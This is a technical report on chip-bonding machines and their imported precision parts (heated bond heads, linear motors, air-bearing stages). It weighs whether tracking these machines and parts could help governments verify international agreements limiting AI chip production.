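# Imported precision parts in chip-bonding machines as a second chokepoint for verifying AI agreements

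## Bonding machines, their parts and their place in checking an AI agreement

A bonder is a machine that places a chip die (a small rectangle of silicon carrying one circuit) on another die, a wafer or a substrate, and joins the two electrically and mechanically. Chipmakers use bonders to stack memory dies and to connect the stacks to a processor. Most processors for large AI models rely on this stacked memory, so governments that agree to limit AI could check on each other partly by tracking who makes, owns and runs bonders.

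The check becomes weaker once a country can assemble its own bonders. Those machines may still depend on imported precision parts, such as motors, position sensors and cameras, which an agreement could also track. How much tracking the parts would help depends largely on how accurately the bonder has to work.

### Why AI processors need stacked memory

A processor running a large AI model has to read billions of stored numbers repeatedly, and it can calculate no faster than they arrive. Ordinary memory chips sit some distance away on a circuit board and connect to the processor through comparatively few wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) connects through many more, much shorter wires. The manufacturer stacks memory dies, runs vertical connections through the silicon, and sets the stack next to the processor on a shared base whose wiring is far finer than a circuit board's.

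The industry calls this kind of assembly advanced packaging. Designers split logic, memory and other functions into separate dies and reassemble them in one package, which improves electrical and thermal performance and saves power, according to Applied Materials in *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder*. Large HBM capacity is so typical of AI chips that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists it among the features inspectors could use to recognise one.

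The equipment maker ASMPT describes its FIREBIRD bonders as proven for stacks of 16 layers. A processor with eight such stacks beside it would need 128 memory dies, and a bonder normally places each die separately.

### One die through a bonder

The die arrives on sticky film stretched across a frame, where a saw or laser has already cut it from the neighbouring dies. The *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC*, a hybrid bonder made by the Dutch company Besi, accepts dies from half a millimetre square up to 33 by 28 millimetres, and as thin as 25 micrometres, less than half the width of a typical human hair. Needles or a stepped ejector push the die up from below while a vacuum tool grips it from above.

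Cameras then photograph alignment marks on the die and matching marks on the target. Software calculates the sideways, lengthways and rotational offsets between the two sets of marks, and motors move the bond head (the moving assembly that holds the die) or the stage under it until the offsets are close to zero. On Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a thermocompression machine, the bond head has seven axes: three set the position and rotation, two control the bond, and two correct tilt. A tilted die touches down on one edge first and can slide.

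Next the head descends. In many designs the camera has to leave the gap between the two surfaces before they can meet, so the machine makes its last movement without the camera, relying on position sensors and on nothing having shifted since the last image. The head then presses, with a force of up to 250 newtons on the Besi thermocompression machine, roughly the weight of 25 kilograms. Depending on the method, it either heats the joint to melt solder, which then sets, or holds two very flat surfaces together until they stick. Finally the head releases the vacuum and returns for the next die.

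These steps take seconds per die. Besi rates its hybrid bonder at up to 2,000 dies an hour, or 1.8 seconds each, but that is a dry-cycle figure that excludes the time spent on actual bonding. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research newsletter, has given 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for thermocompression, though its figures are now some years old.

A handful of parts carry most of the burden of accuracy:

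- The bond head grips the die, levels it and applies the force.
- The heater and its temperature controller bring the joint to the right temperature and keep the rest of the machine from warming unevenly.
- Linear motors push the moving axes directly, without screws or gears that would add play.
- Air-bearing stages carry the moving platforms on a thin film of pressurised air, so that friction does not make them stick and jump.
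- Optical encoders read a fine ruled scale to tell the controller where each axis is.
- Alignment cameras find the marks on the die and on its target.

### Thermocompression and hybrid bonding

Thermocompression bonding presses two dies together under heat, usually melting small solder bumps between them. It suits HBM because the head holds a thin die flat while the joint forms. According to SemiAnalysis, the applied force keeps the gap between the dies even and free of tilt. The process needs accuracy that is high by ordinary standards but not extreme. ASMPT quotes 2.0 micrometres for FIREBIRD and says that more than 500 of its thermocompression systems are used in mass production. An older Besi brochure gives 2 micrometres "at 3 sigma" for the company's own machine, which means that about 99.7 per cent of placements fall within that distance if the errors follow a bell curve.

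Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until the copper contacts and the insulator around them are almost perfectly flat, and the bonder brings the surfaces together. In the process Semiconductor Today describes on a Besi machine, the insulator bonds at room temperature, and heating many dies at once later completes the copper connections. The contacts can be less than a micrometre across. With a placement error of 2 micrometres, which would be harmless on a large solder bump, a contact this small would miss its counterpart and might touch the next one.

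Molten solder tends to pull a freely resting part towards its pads, which helps correct placement errors. In hybrid bonding, the parts no longer centre themselves during heat treatment, according to I-Connect007's *ASMPT*, a trade report on one such machine. Besi therefore specifies a placement accuracy of 100 nanometres at 3 sigma for its hybrid bonder, twenty times finer than the thermocompression figure. It also offers ISO class 3 air in the working area, which means at most 1,000 particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre. The accuracy figure comes from a test with glass on glass, measured at the worst corner. Real dies bend and carry dirt, so accuracy may be worse on a production line.

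The value of tracking parts depends heavily on which of the two methods AI memory will use, and the suppliers' statements support both. In a March 2026 white paper, ASMPT argued that HBM should move towards hybrid bonding, which conducts heat and electricity better and leaves almost no gap between dies, but it offered thermocompression, with a step that strips oxide from the metal, for the short term. ASMPT sells both kinds of machine, so it has no obvious reason to favour either. Thermocompression is also getting finer. Kulicke & Soffa's *K&S TCB 技術賦能先進封裝與異質整合*, a Chinese-language product paper, gives a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring joints) of 10 micrometres with solder, and 5 or less when the machine presses copper directly onto copper.

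Chips can also be bonded without die bonders. In May 2026 the Belgian research centre imec (2026) and the toolmaker EV Group reported hybrid bonding at a pitch of 200 nanometres, achieved by joining whole wafers before they are cut into dies. This requires a different machine, which a register of die bonders alone would not include.

### Checking an agreement through its machines

Equipment-based verification means checking an agreement on AI chips by tracking who makes, owns and uses the machines that produce the chips. Toolmakers would report each machine they sell, owners would declare where it is, and inspectors would compare its capacity with the number of chips its owner reports making. Inspectors would ask for an explanation if a machine was not where its owner had declared it, or if output exceeded what the declared machines could produce.

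Most published proposals concentrate on the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, three include inspections of chip factories, and only two include export controls on the factories' equipment.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. To rule out hidden data centres, it proposes following random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, but it does not propose tracking the machines that make the chips. It does mention rules on manufacturing AI hardware, as a costly way to slow the growth of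 computing power if governments needed more time.

Other proposals go further up the supply chain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors visit chip factories to determine what they produce and examine samples, possibly midway through production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds restrictions on critical equipment and on materials such as silicon wafers. Its example of critical equipment is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns and is made only by the Dutch company ASML.

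The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" to include advanced-packaging equipment, and it puts HBM production and packaging under monitoring. Sales of chips between members would normally go through, but a sale of manufacturing equipment would need the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the machine or leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip stays useful for a few years while a factory keeps producing chips, and because a country could join, build up its supply chain and then withdraw.

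Under these definitions, a bonder would almost certainly count as equipment. An encoder or a linear motor on its own probably would not, unless the negotiators included it in the annex that will contain the full list. The draft also restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips. A national programme to build better bonders might fall under that article, but it is unclear from the text whether work on a general-purpose motor would.

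The proposal that comes closest to tracking machine parts is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2024). They suggest that intelligence agencies and an international body track the main elements of the chip supply chain, from raw materials through EUV machines to clean-room components. They rate the idea's feasibility as medium, estimate that it would take one to three years to set up, and leave the details to later work. They also doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and the same doubt applies to many machine parts.

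How urgent this is remains debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking equipment would strengthen an agreement, but they expect the search for hidden data centres full of existing chips to fail sooner, and a register of bonders would not help with that search. They also judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex.

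That last judgement fits lithography better than bonding. SemiAnalysis put the price of an advanced thermocompression bonder at about $1.25 million, while an EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A bonder is also much easier to copy and hide. At 500 to 1,000 dies an hour, one machine could stack the memory for four to eight of the 128-die processors in the earlier example every hour, or some 34,000 to 68,000 a year if it never stopped. No real production line would come near that yearly total, and the machine would need a steady supply of finished dies. Still, Scher and colleagues would place any cluster above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors under monitoring, and with a limit that low, even one undeclared bonder matters.

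IAPS writes that China has so far matched foreign capabilities only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. "Packaging" covers everything from gluing a cheap chip into a plastic case to stacking sixteen memory dies, so the remark does not show that China can build a bonder for HBM. But it does suggest that a check that depends on imported bonders could stop working sooner than one that depends on imported lithography machines, which is why this report examines the parts inside the bonders.

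### Four tests for a part worth tracking

A second-tier chokepoint is a part inside a production tool that few suppliers make and that the tool cannot work without. For a part to be of use in verification, it has to pass four tests:

1. The tool needs the part. With a clearly worse one, the bonder no longer places dies well enough for production.
2. Few firms make it, so that a small number of governments can see or stop most sales.
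3. It is slow to replace. The measure is substitution time, the time a state needs to replace the imported part with a domestic one that performs well enough in production.
4. Individual units can be traced, from the maker through any distributor to a particular machine, by serial number or some other mark that is hard to remove.

A part has to pass all four tests. An excellent encoder from a single supplier is not a chokepoint if a mediocre one would work, and a part that nobody else can make is of little use to inspectors if it ships in bulk with nothing to identify each unit. Passing one test can also make another harder to pass. Makers of precision parts often sell to many industries, which keeps them in business and good at their work but also means that most of their customers have nothing to do with AI.

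Developing a domestic substitute for any part of a bonder would probably take far less time and money than EUV lithography, which ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion bringing to market, according to IAPS. A state can also work on the bonder and its parts at the same time. If the domestic encoder is ready a year after the domestic bonder, tracking encoders adds only one year to the substitution time, however long the encoder took to develop.

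### An alignment error budget

Simple arithmetic can address only one of the tests, whether a bonder needs the part. Engineers draw up an alignment error budget, which lists the sources of error in a bonder and the share of the total placement error that each may contribute. The figures below are for a hypothetical machine.

| Source of error | Size (nm) | Square (nm²) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
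| Encoder misreads the position of an axis | 20 | 400 | 17% |
| Camera misjudges the position of the marks | 20 | 400 | 17% |
| Parts expand with heat between photograph and contact | 30 | 900 | 39% |
| Stage and head drift sideways during the descent | 25 | 625 | 27% |
| Combined | 48 | 2,325 | 100% |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

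√(20² + 20² + 30² + 25²) = √2,325 ≈ 48 nanometres

Because the errors are squared before they are added, heat expansion contributes more than twice as much to the sum of squares as the camera error, though it is one and a half times the size. Halving heat expansion lowers the total to 41 nanometres, while halving the camera error lowers it only to 45. The total assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a warm machine can disturb the stage, the encoder scale and the camera mount together. If all four errors always acted in the same direction, they would add up to 95 nanometres.

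Suppose a state has to use a worse domestic part. If the bonder must stay within 50 nanometres and the other error terms don't change, heat expansion can grow from 30 nanometres to only about 33 before the machine exceeds that limit. A part ten per cent worse would just about use up the margin. At 100 nanometres, the figure Besi publishes, heat expansion could reach 93, so a part three times as bad would still pass. Even for hybrid bonding, then, how much the loss of a given imported part limits a state depends on how demanding the product is.

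An accuracy target of 1.5 micrometres, somewhat tighter than the figure ASMPT quotes for stacking HBM, barely limits the choice of parts. If all four errors were ten times larger, the total would be 482 nanometres, less than a third of the allowance. All four would have to be about thirty-one times larger to use it up, and any one of them could reach nearly 1,500 nanometres if the others stayed the same. A maker with that target can use far more ordinary encoders, cameras and stages.

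The budget covers only placement. A thermocompression head also has to heat the solder quickly and evenly, press with the right force and cool before it releases the chip. A poor heater can ruin a joint even when the chip is placed correctly.

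## The heated bond head and its temperature control

The heat that melts the solder in thermocompression bonding also makes the bond head expand, which moves the die. The machine therefore has to control temperature, force and height together.

### Inside the head

*Bond heads for thermocompression bonders* (Wasserman and Schmidt-Lange, 2016), a Kulicke & Soffa patent, describes a fairly typical head. At the top, one motor moves the head up and down, a second drive turns it, and a tilt mechanism levels it. Below them, a load cell measures the pressing force. An insulating block under the load cell carries the electrical, air and water connections and keeps heat away from the motors. A cooling chamber, a heater and the tool, a flat plate that holds the die by suction, are under the block.

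The heater is usually a ceramic pulse heater, a thin plate containing a metal track that a burst of current heats in about a second. The patent *Heater for bonding apparatus and method of cooling the same* lists platinum or tungsten for the track. Aluminium nitride is the common choice for the ceramic because it conducts heat well but not electricity. In a 2007 Tech Briefs article, Hongy Lin of the American heater maker Watlow compared ceramics. In Lin's computer model, an alumina heater came under about three times as much stress as an aluminium nitride one. The hottest and coldest points of a silicon nitride heater differed by 7.4 °C, compared with 1.1 °C for aluminium nitride.

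The heater also has to cool quickly, but any cold mass touching it slows the next heating. Wasserman and Schmidt-Lange offer two solutions. The cooling chamber can move away while the heater warms up and press against it afterwards, or it can stay in place and hold liquid during cooling and air during heating.

The heater in the FC3000L2, for example, a bonder from the Japanese company Toray Engineering, warms a 22-millimetre square at 200 °C per second and can reach 450 °C, according to Spirox's *覆晶热压键合设备(CoS)*, a product page in Chinese. The standard head presses with 9.8 to 490 newtons (roughly the weight of 1 to 50 kilograms), and an exchangeable low-force head goes down to about the weight of 10 grams. The page advertises an accuracy of 1.5 micrometres at 3 sigma, but its specification table gives 2 micrometres, measured on Toray's own test substrate, which is probably the safer figure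 to use. The FC3000L2 places dies on package substrates, while the related FC3000W places them on wafers, which is closer to HBM work. *Toray FlipChip Bonder*, an equipment page from the Canadian research centre C2MI, also gives 2 micrometres for the FC3000W.

Those accuracy figures cover sideways position but not tilt. On a die 10 millimetres wide, a tilt of six thousandths of a degree raises one edge by a micrometre. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *High-Force Chip Bonder*, a page on a laboratory machine that presses with up to 2,000 newtons, advises users with uneven samples to add three small reflective areas before levelling.

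### Following a temperature curve

The operator programs a curve of temperature against time. A sensor inside the heater measures the actual temperature, and the controller raises or lowers the current to bring the temperature back to the curve. Many controllers use a PID rule, in which the correction depends on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. With a self-tuning PID controller, Lin's heater could warm at 150 °C per second and overshoot a 400 °C target by less than 5 °C.

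The die's temperature always lags slightly behind the sensor reading. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 conference paper by Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues from Kulicke & Soffa, reports infrared camera measurements of this lag. The surface of a die 125 micrometres thick lagged by 160 to 170 milliseconds, or more than 30 °C at a heating rate of 200 °C per second. The machine had to hold its top temperature for half a second to bring the far side of the die within about 5 °C of the target. Temperatures across the die varied by ±5 °C during heating and ±2 °C at the 280 °C peak.

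Thermocompression machines then on the market took 7 to 15 seconds to heat and cool. The new head went from 160 to 280 °C and back in about 2.5 seconds, including a one-second hold.

Heating speed can also determine whether a stack works at all. Colosimo and colleagues stacked four thin dies without underfill, the resin that normally fills the gaps between them. At close to 200 °C per second, the solder under each new die melted while the joints below stayed solid. At about 100 °C per second, some of the lower solder melted again whenever the top joints formed well, and the engineers lost control of the gap between those lower dies. Heating speed matters less to a manufacturer that applies a film or paste before bonding, since the film largely sets during bonding and should hold the lower dies in place.

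Their computer model gives another reason to heat the joints quickly. Long copper lines draw more heat from a joint than short ones, so neighbouring joints stay molten for different lengths of time. Doubling the heating rate to 200 °C per second cut the difference from 420 to 300 milliseconds, which gave the solder less time to run out of the joint.

### Force, height and expansion

Once the die touches down, the load cell measures how hard the head is pressing, and the controller uses that reading to hold a set force. This works well while the solder bumps are solid. When they melt, they offer little resistance, so if the controller kept the same force setting, the head would drive the die down and squeeze the solder sideways. The controller has to detect the melting and switch from holding a set force to holding a set height.

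In *Manufacturing Apparatus and Manufacturing Method of Semiconductor Device*, a patent on such a machine, the sign of melting is a drop in the load. Until that happens, the controller keeps setting a target position slightly below the head's actual one. Counting positions upwards, it recalculates the target at every sample:

target position = measured position + thermal expansion during one sample − a small fixed offset

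A drive of this kind generally pushes harder the further it is from its target, so a constant offset gives a roughly constant push even as the head expands. A separate patent with the same title covers the next step. Just before the solder melts, the head rises slightly to release the distortion caused by pressing, because otherwise it could spring downwards as the solder gave way. The drive then moves up and down to cancel the head's expansion and contraction, which keeps the gap under the die constant.

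These movements are small, but they matter because the joints are small too. Aluminium nitride grows by about 4.5 parts per million for each degree, so a heater 3 millimetres thick becomes 2.7 micrometres thicker when it warms by 200 °C. The tool below it and the block above it also expand, which adds to the movement. Panasonic (2016) explains in a patent that a thicker ceramic heater expands more and can crush fine solder bumps.

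The heater also expands sideways, by about 20 micrometres if it is 22 millimetres wide. If it were fixed at one edge, its centre and the die would move by 10 micrometres, five times the placement error in Toray's table. Wasserman and Schmidt-Lange therefore mount the heater on flexures, springy supports that bend most easily towards or away from the centre. This lets the heater expand evenly in all directions while the middle of the die stays in place.

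### How much power the heater needs

A plate of aluminium nitride 22 millimetres square and 3 millimetres thick has a volume of 1.45 cubic centimetres. Innovacera's *Hot-Pressed Aluminum Nitride Heater Cover Introduction* gives a density of 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so the plate weighs 4.8 grams. Each gram takes about 0.74 joules to warm by one degree at room temperature. Heating the plate at 200 °C per second therefore requires:

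4.8 g × 0.74 J/(g·°C) × 200 °C/s ≈ 710 W

The thickness is an assumption, and a thinner plate would need proportionally less power. Other factors raise the power needed. Aluminium nitride takes up more heat per degree as it gets hotter, so near 280 °C the same plate would need closer to 1,000 watts, and the tool, the die and the cooling parts also draw heat. Lin's measurements suggest that these additions matter. Lin's heater warmed at nearly 150 °C per second using 1,000 watts per square inch, which would be 750 watts over Toray's 22-millimetre square. That is slightly more power than the estimate, but the heater still warmed more slowly.

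Many electric kettles use more power than that, so a state building its own bonders could easily supply it. It would be much harder to spread the heat evenly through a plate the size of a postage stamp, remove it within a second or two, and repeat this hundreds of thousands of times.

### Who makes the head and the heater

The evidence mostly suggests that bonder makers develop the bond head themselves rather than buy it from a specialist. Wasserman and Schmidt-Lange write that parts of their head, including the vertical motor, the rotation drive and the tilt mechanism, may be found on a bonder that Kulicke & Soffa already sold, and Colosimo and colleagues report that the company also developed the heater. Spirox's English product page for Toray's machine, *Flip Chip Bonder (CoS)*, refers to the machine's "own unique ceramic heater". *Electronic Component Mounting Apparatus and the Same Method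 Thereof*, a patent from the Japanese company Shinkawa, describes a bonding tool that has its own cooling passage and is heated by a ceramic heater in the base above.

However, patents and product pages do not show who fired the ceramic. Toray could have had a ceramics company make it from Toray's drawings and still called the heater its own.

The heater is available as a separate part. Eurotherm's *ULTRAMIC® Advanced Ceramic Heaters* offers Watlow's aluminium nitride heaters, which reach up to 400 °C and heat at up to 150 °C per second, somewhat below Toray's figures. The South Korean company BOBOO HITECH lists "Advanced Packaging Heaters" among its products. Cerameric sells a pulse heater for flip-chip assembly with a built-in temperature sensor and cooling. Kyocera, in *Energy Conversion Devices*, offers custom heaters with the element and ceramic sintered together, but describes them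 as for industrial and automotive use. Nootens, Bachelder and colleagues (2016), in *Thermocompression bonding apparatus and method*, applied for a patent on a more specialised design, a multi-layer heater with several separately powered elements.

The makers of the controllers are harder to identify. Nippon Avionics' *Pulse Heat Unit Series* covers power supplies and heads for pulse heating that the company sells as standard units, and ordinary industrial controllers can follow a PID rule. But a bonder's temperature loop has to work closely with its force and height loops, which gives a toolmaker good reason to write the temperature-control software itself.

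This makes the heater a more realistic entry than the head in a register of parts. If the toolmaker builds the head, it rarely changes hands except inside a finished machine or as a spare.

Heaters also wear out. Lin's test heaters lasted about 460,000 cycles on average. At the 500 to 1,000 dies an hour that SemiAnalysis gives for thermocompression, a single head would reach that in 19 to 38 days of continuous work. The real interval is probably far longer, because Lin's results date from 2007 and Lin cycled the heaters between 100 and 700 °C, which is much harsher than bonding. A country that built its bonders around imported heaters would still need replacements, and inspectors could watch that trade. But the country could easily stockpile heaters, since even at Lin's failure rate one machine would use fewer than 20 a year, weighing under 100 grams in total.

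### The Xi'an study and Chinese heaters

The evidence on whether Chinese companies could make these heaters is indirect. *Research on Improving Temperature Uniformity of Wafer Bonding Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines a heated stage for bonding whole 200-millimetre wafers. The team came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, Southeast University and the Second Research Institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics group. In the stage, the wafers lie between two metal plates with heating wires coiled inside them.

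The team warmed the stage at 10 °C per minute, pausing at intervals up to 450 °C, and measured the temperature at eight points. At 450 °C the hottest and coldest points differed by 8.3 °C, or 1.9 per cent of the average. A computer model reproduced all eight readings to within 1.1 °C. The team then used the model to calculate the temperature over the whole working surface, including the cooler edge, which the sensors had not reached, and found a difference of 14.4 °C, or 3.2 per cent.

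The wires caused much of this non-uniformity. They spiral outwards, so neither plate heats symmetrically, and the hot areas of the two plates were close enough to reinforce each other. In simulation, turning the upper plate by 50 degrees put the hot areas on opposite sides and reduced the non-uniformity to 1.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues point out that fixed bolt holes make this change inconvenient on existing machines.

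They also quote temperature non-uniformity below 1 per cent for wafer bonders from SUSS of Germany and EV Group of Austria, and below 1.5 per cent for a Chinese machine. They conclude that China still lags somewhat. The gap looks modest for wafer stages, and the team clearly knows how to find the cause of an uneven temperature.

The Xi'an study is weak evidence about pulse heaters, because a team could have written it without being able to build a heater like Kulicke & Soffa's. That company's head warms 1,200 times faster than the Xi'an stage did. At its peak, temperatures across a die about a centimetre wide stay within a 4 °C band, or 1.4 per cent by the same formula.

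Chinese companies already make the ceramic. Fujian Huaqing Electronic Material Technology produces aluminium nitride substrates in volume and says their quality equals that of substrates from the Japanese makers Maruwa and Kyocera. Innovacera, based in Xiamen, sells heater covers in the same material. DirectIndustry's *China Advances in Domestic Production of Ceramic Heaters for Semiconductor Industry*, a vendor's account, describes progress with heaters for chipmaking tools, mainly those that warm whole wafers during deposition and etching. These are all companies' descriptions of their own industry, and a plate that survives hundreds of thousands of rapid cycles is harder to make than a flat substrate or a wafer heater.

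### What changes with hybrid bonding

A hybrid bonder has no solder to melt, so it does not need a pulse heater, but its head has to stay at a constant temperature. A 10-millimetre piece of aluminium nitride grows by 45 nanometres when it warms by one degree, which is nearly half of the 100 nanometres that Besi allows for total placement error. Steel expands more than twice as much. If the temperature of a 100-millimetre steel bracket changed by a fortieth of a degree, it would use up the 30 nanometres allowed for heat expansion in the earlier error budget. The heater therefore hardly matters, and the difficult parts are the temperature sensors, cooling circuits and materials that barely expand.

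HBM makers have not reached that point. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi showed a thermocompression bonder for HBM4 memory in October and plans another model for 2027. The industry had expected hybrid bonding to arrive with HBM5, but cost and process problems such as dishing, the shallow hollows that polishing leaves in the copper, may delay it, according to *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026). *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D beyond HBM5* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links continued development to taller stacks, which demand greater accuracy. Heated heads will probably matter for some years, but a register built around them could lose much of its value within one or two generations of memory.

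### The four tests applied to the heater

Thermocompression needs a heated head, but not always the best one. Colosimo and colleagues put the throughput of earlier two-head machines at 300 to 400 dies an hour. At 300 an hour, one machine running nonstop could place the dies for about 20,000 of the 128-die processors a year. Those machines were not necessarily good enough for today's HBM, and slow heating caused defects in the four-die stack. Still, a state with mediocre heaters might manage by using more machines and a film between the dies.

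The supply is not very concentrated either. Companies in the United States, Japan and South Korea sell ceramic heaters, and toolmakers design their own. Far fewer may be able to match Toray's 200 °C per second with good uniformity and a long life, but the public specifications do not show whether this is so.

Substitution time is the most uncertain of the four. Chinese companies already make the ceramic, and the basic designs have been public for more than a decade. A newcomer would still have to learn, mostly by trial and error, how to lay out the track, bond it to the ceramic and keep the plate from cracking. A few years seems a reasonable guess, though it could be less for a company that already makes wafer heaters.

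The heater's biggest weakness as a chokepoint is that it is hard to trace. It weighs a few grams, is sold from catalogues and has uses outside AI chips. A maker could engrave a serial number on it, but inspectors would have to open the bond head to read the number. A complete head would be easier to trace because it is larger and built for a particular machine, but a state that assembles its own bonders can also assemble its own heads.

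## Linear motors and air-bearing stages

A bonder has to move each die, often hundreds of millimetres, and then stop it within a small fraction of a micrometre of its target. Besides linear motors and air bearings, this always requires a motion controller, which reads the position of every axis thousands of times a second and sets the current in each motor. It may also require a second, much smaller stage for the final correction.

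### How a linear motor pushes

A linear motor works like a rotary electric motor that someone has cut open and laid flat. One part is a track of permanent magnets with alternating north and south poles, and the other is a set of coils that moves along it. The magnetic field pushes sideways on any wire that carries current across it:

force = field strength × current × length of wire in the field

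*AXY110 Air-bearing XY stage*, a specification from the Chinese precision-stage maker Shanghai Yinguan Semiconductor Technology, lists a continuous force of 39 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kilograms. In a field of 0.5 tesla, 20 metres of wire carrying 3.9 amperes would produce that force. The controller shifts the current between the coils as they pass over the magnets, so the push always points the same way.

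More current gives more force, but the heat in the coils grows with the square of the current. The AXY110's peak force of 85 newtons is 2.2 times its continuous force and produces 4.8 times the heat, so the motor could spend only about a fifth of its time at the peak. The heat also makes nearby parts of the machine expand.

Many linear motors have coils wound around iron teeth, which concentrate the field and increase the force. But the magnets also attract the iron. This pull changes as each tooth passes each magnet, so the carriage moves in tiny jerks, an effect called cogging. The attraction also pulls the carriage down onto its track, often with several times the force that drives it along. An ironless motor has its coils set in resin instead. SelectScience's *PI Planar XY Air Bearing Stage Provides Better Motion Fidelity*, a notice about a stage from the German company PI, describes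 such motors as smooth and free of cogging and magnetic attraction. But an ironless motor produces less force for its size, and the resin carries heat away poorly.

### How an air bearing carries a load

Compressed air flows through small holes or a porous surface into a gap, typically about 5 micrometres high, between the carriage and its guide. If a load pushes the carriage down, the gap narrows and the air escapes less easily. The pressure under the carriage then rises until it balances the load.

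A smaller gap makes the bearing stiffer, because the flow through a thin gap varies with the cube of its height. At the same pressure, lowering the carriage by one micrometre cuts the flow by 27 per cent if the gap was 10 micrometres, but by 49 per cent if it was 5. The same movement therefore changes the pressure more when the gap is smaller.

Stiffness matters because the bonder presses on the stage. If the bearing had a stiffness of 200 newtons per micrometre, the 250 newtons that Besi's thermocompression head can apply would lower the stage by 1.25 micrometres. A drop of that size does little harm if the stage stays level, but a force applied off-centre would also tilt it.

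An air bearing can only push, so something has to hold the carriage down and keep the gap small. The PI stage uses magnets on one axis and a vacuum under the part that floats on the flat base. Both surfaces must be flat to well within the gap's height. Newport's *HybrYX Hybrid Air Bearing XY Stage* gives a flatness of 0.6 micrometres for a stage with 350 by 650 millimetres of travel, about one part in a million of the longer distance. The air must be dry, oil-free and finely filtered, because oil can clog the holes and a particle as large as the gap can scratch both surfaces.

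Designers do not always need air bearings in every direction. Yinguan, which also publishes datasheets under the name YG-ST, describes one such stage in *HS1000 Series METIS Multi-Axis Motion System* (2024). It uses mechanical guides for horizontal movement and air to keep that movement flat. MKS, Newport's parent company, makes a similar trade-off to reduce cost. Its *HYBRYX HD* offers the advantages of a single-plane air-bearing stage at what MKS calls a much lower price.

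Magnetic levitation might eventually replace air bearings. In October 2026 PI showed platforms that float on magnetic fields, with active control of movement along three axes and rotation about them, according to AZoNano's *6-DOF MagLev Systems for Advanced Packaging Introduced at SEMICON West 2026* (2026). These were demonstrators, but if they reached production, a register that listed only "air-bearing stages" would not cover them.

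### Waiting for the stage to settle

When a stage stops quickly, it and the frame around it keep swinging for a moment. The bonder has to wait until the swing is smaller than the error it can tolerate. The swing usually shrinks by about the same proportion in each cycle, which gives a waiting time of:

time = ln(starting swing ÷ allowed swing) ÷ (2π × frequency × damping ratio)

The damping ratio measures how quickly the motion dies away. Suppose a stage starts with a swing of 10 micrometres at 50 hertz and has a damping ratio of 0.05. The swing takes 0.38 seconds to fall to 25 nanometres, the share allowed for the stage and head in the earlier error budget. A thermocompression machine could allow ten times as much, 250 nanometres, which the swing reaches after 0.23 seconds. A hybrid bonder would have to wait longer, because 250 nanometres is two and a half times the total error Besi allows.

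A less rigid stage that vibrated at 25 hertz would need twice as long. Adding 0.38 seconds to Besi's 1.8-second dry cycle would lower output from 2,000 dies an hour to about 1,650, so a state using this stage would need roughly six machines to match the output of five. In thermocompression the loss would be smaller, because heating and cooling take longer than any of these waits.

Waiting longer for a machine to settle does not remove every error, because pumps and footsteps keep shaking it after the vibration from its own motion has died away, and slow thermal expansion gets worse with time. For hybrid bonding, the limit on accuracy is how still the stage stays after it settles.

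*Aerotech's new Planar HD air bearing stage provides higher throughput performance*, a 2009 product notice, gives the stage a speed of 2 metres per second and an acceleration of 5 g, compared with 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 g for a typical rival. To move 300 millimetres, the faster stage would need 0.19 seconds and the slower one 0.70. Aerotech estimated a throughput gain of only 50 per cent, presumably because the rest of the cycle takes the same time with either stage.

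Hard acceleration shakes the machine, which then takes longer to settle. YiNGUAN's *Advanced Packaging Die Bonder Motion System* offers a balance mass, a weight that moves in the opposite direction to absorb the recoil. Bressi (2026), interviewed in *When mechanics become yield-critical*, recommends a stiffer structure, which vibrates at a higher frequency and so settles sooner. Bressi also recommends accelerometers, which let the controller react more strongly without overshooting.

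In a gantry, two motors drive the two ends of one beam, which makes the controller's task harder. If the ends of a half-metre beam are one micrometre out of step, the beam turns by two millionths of a radian, and a bond head that hangs 100 millimetres to one side of it shifts by 200 nanometres. ACS Motion Control's *Smarter Gantry and MIMO Control for Hybrid Bonding* argues that controllers which treat each motor separately cannot keep up with such interactions, and offers software that calculates all the motor currents together.

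ACS also advertises "sub-nanometer resolution and accuracy". The resolution is plausible, since it is the smallest step the electronics can distinguish. But a half-metre steel beam grows by a nanometre when it warms by less than 0.0002°C, so no controller by itself could deliver that accuracy on a working gantry.

### A coarse stage and a fine stage

Three figures describe how well a stage positions a load. Accuracy is how close it comes to the commanded position, repeatability is how closely it returns to the same position, and stability is how still it stays there. A stage can have poor accuracy but excellent stability. The L4S210-350, another Yinguan stage on the YG-ST site, is accurate to within 10 micrometres as built and 1 micrometre after calibration, when software corrects for errors measured in advance. Once stopped, it moves by no more than 2 nanometres.

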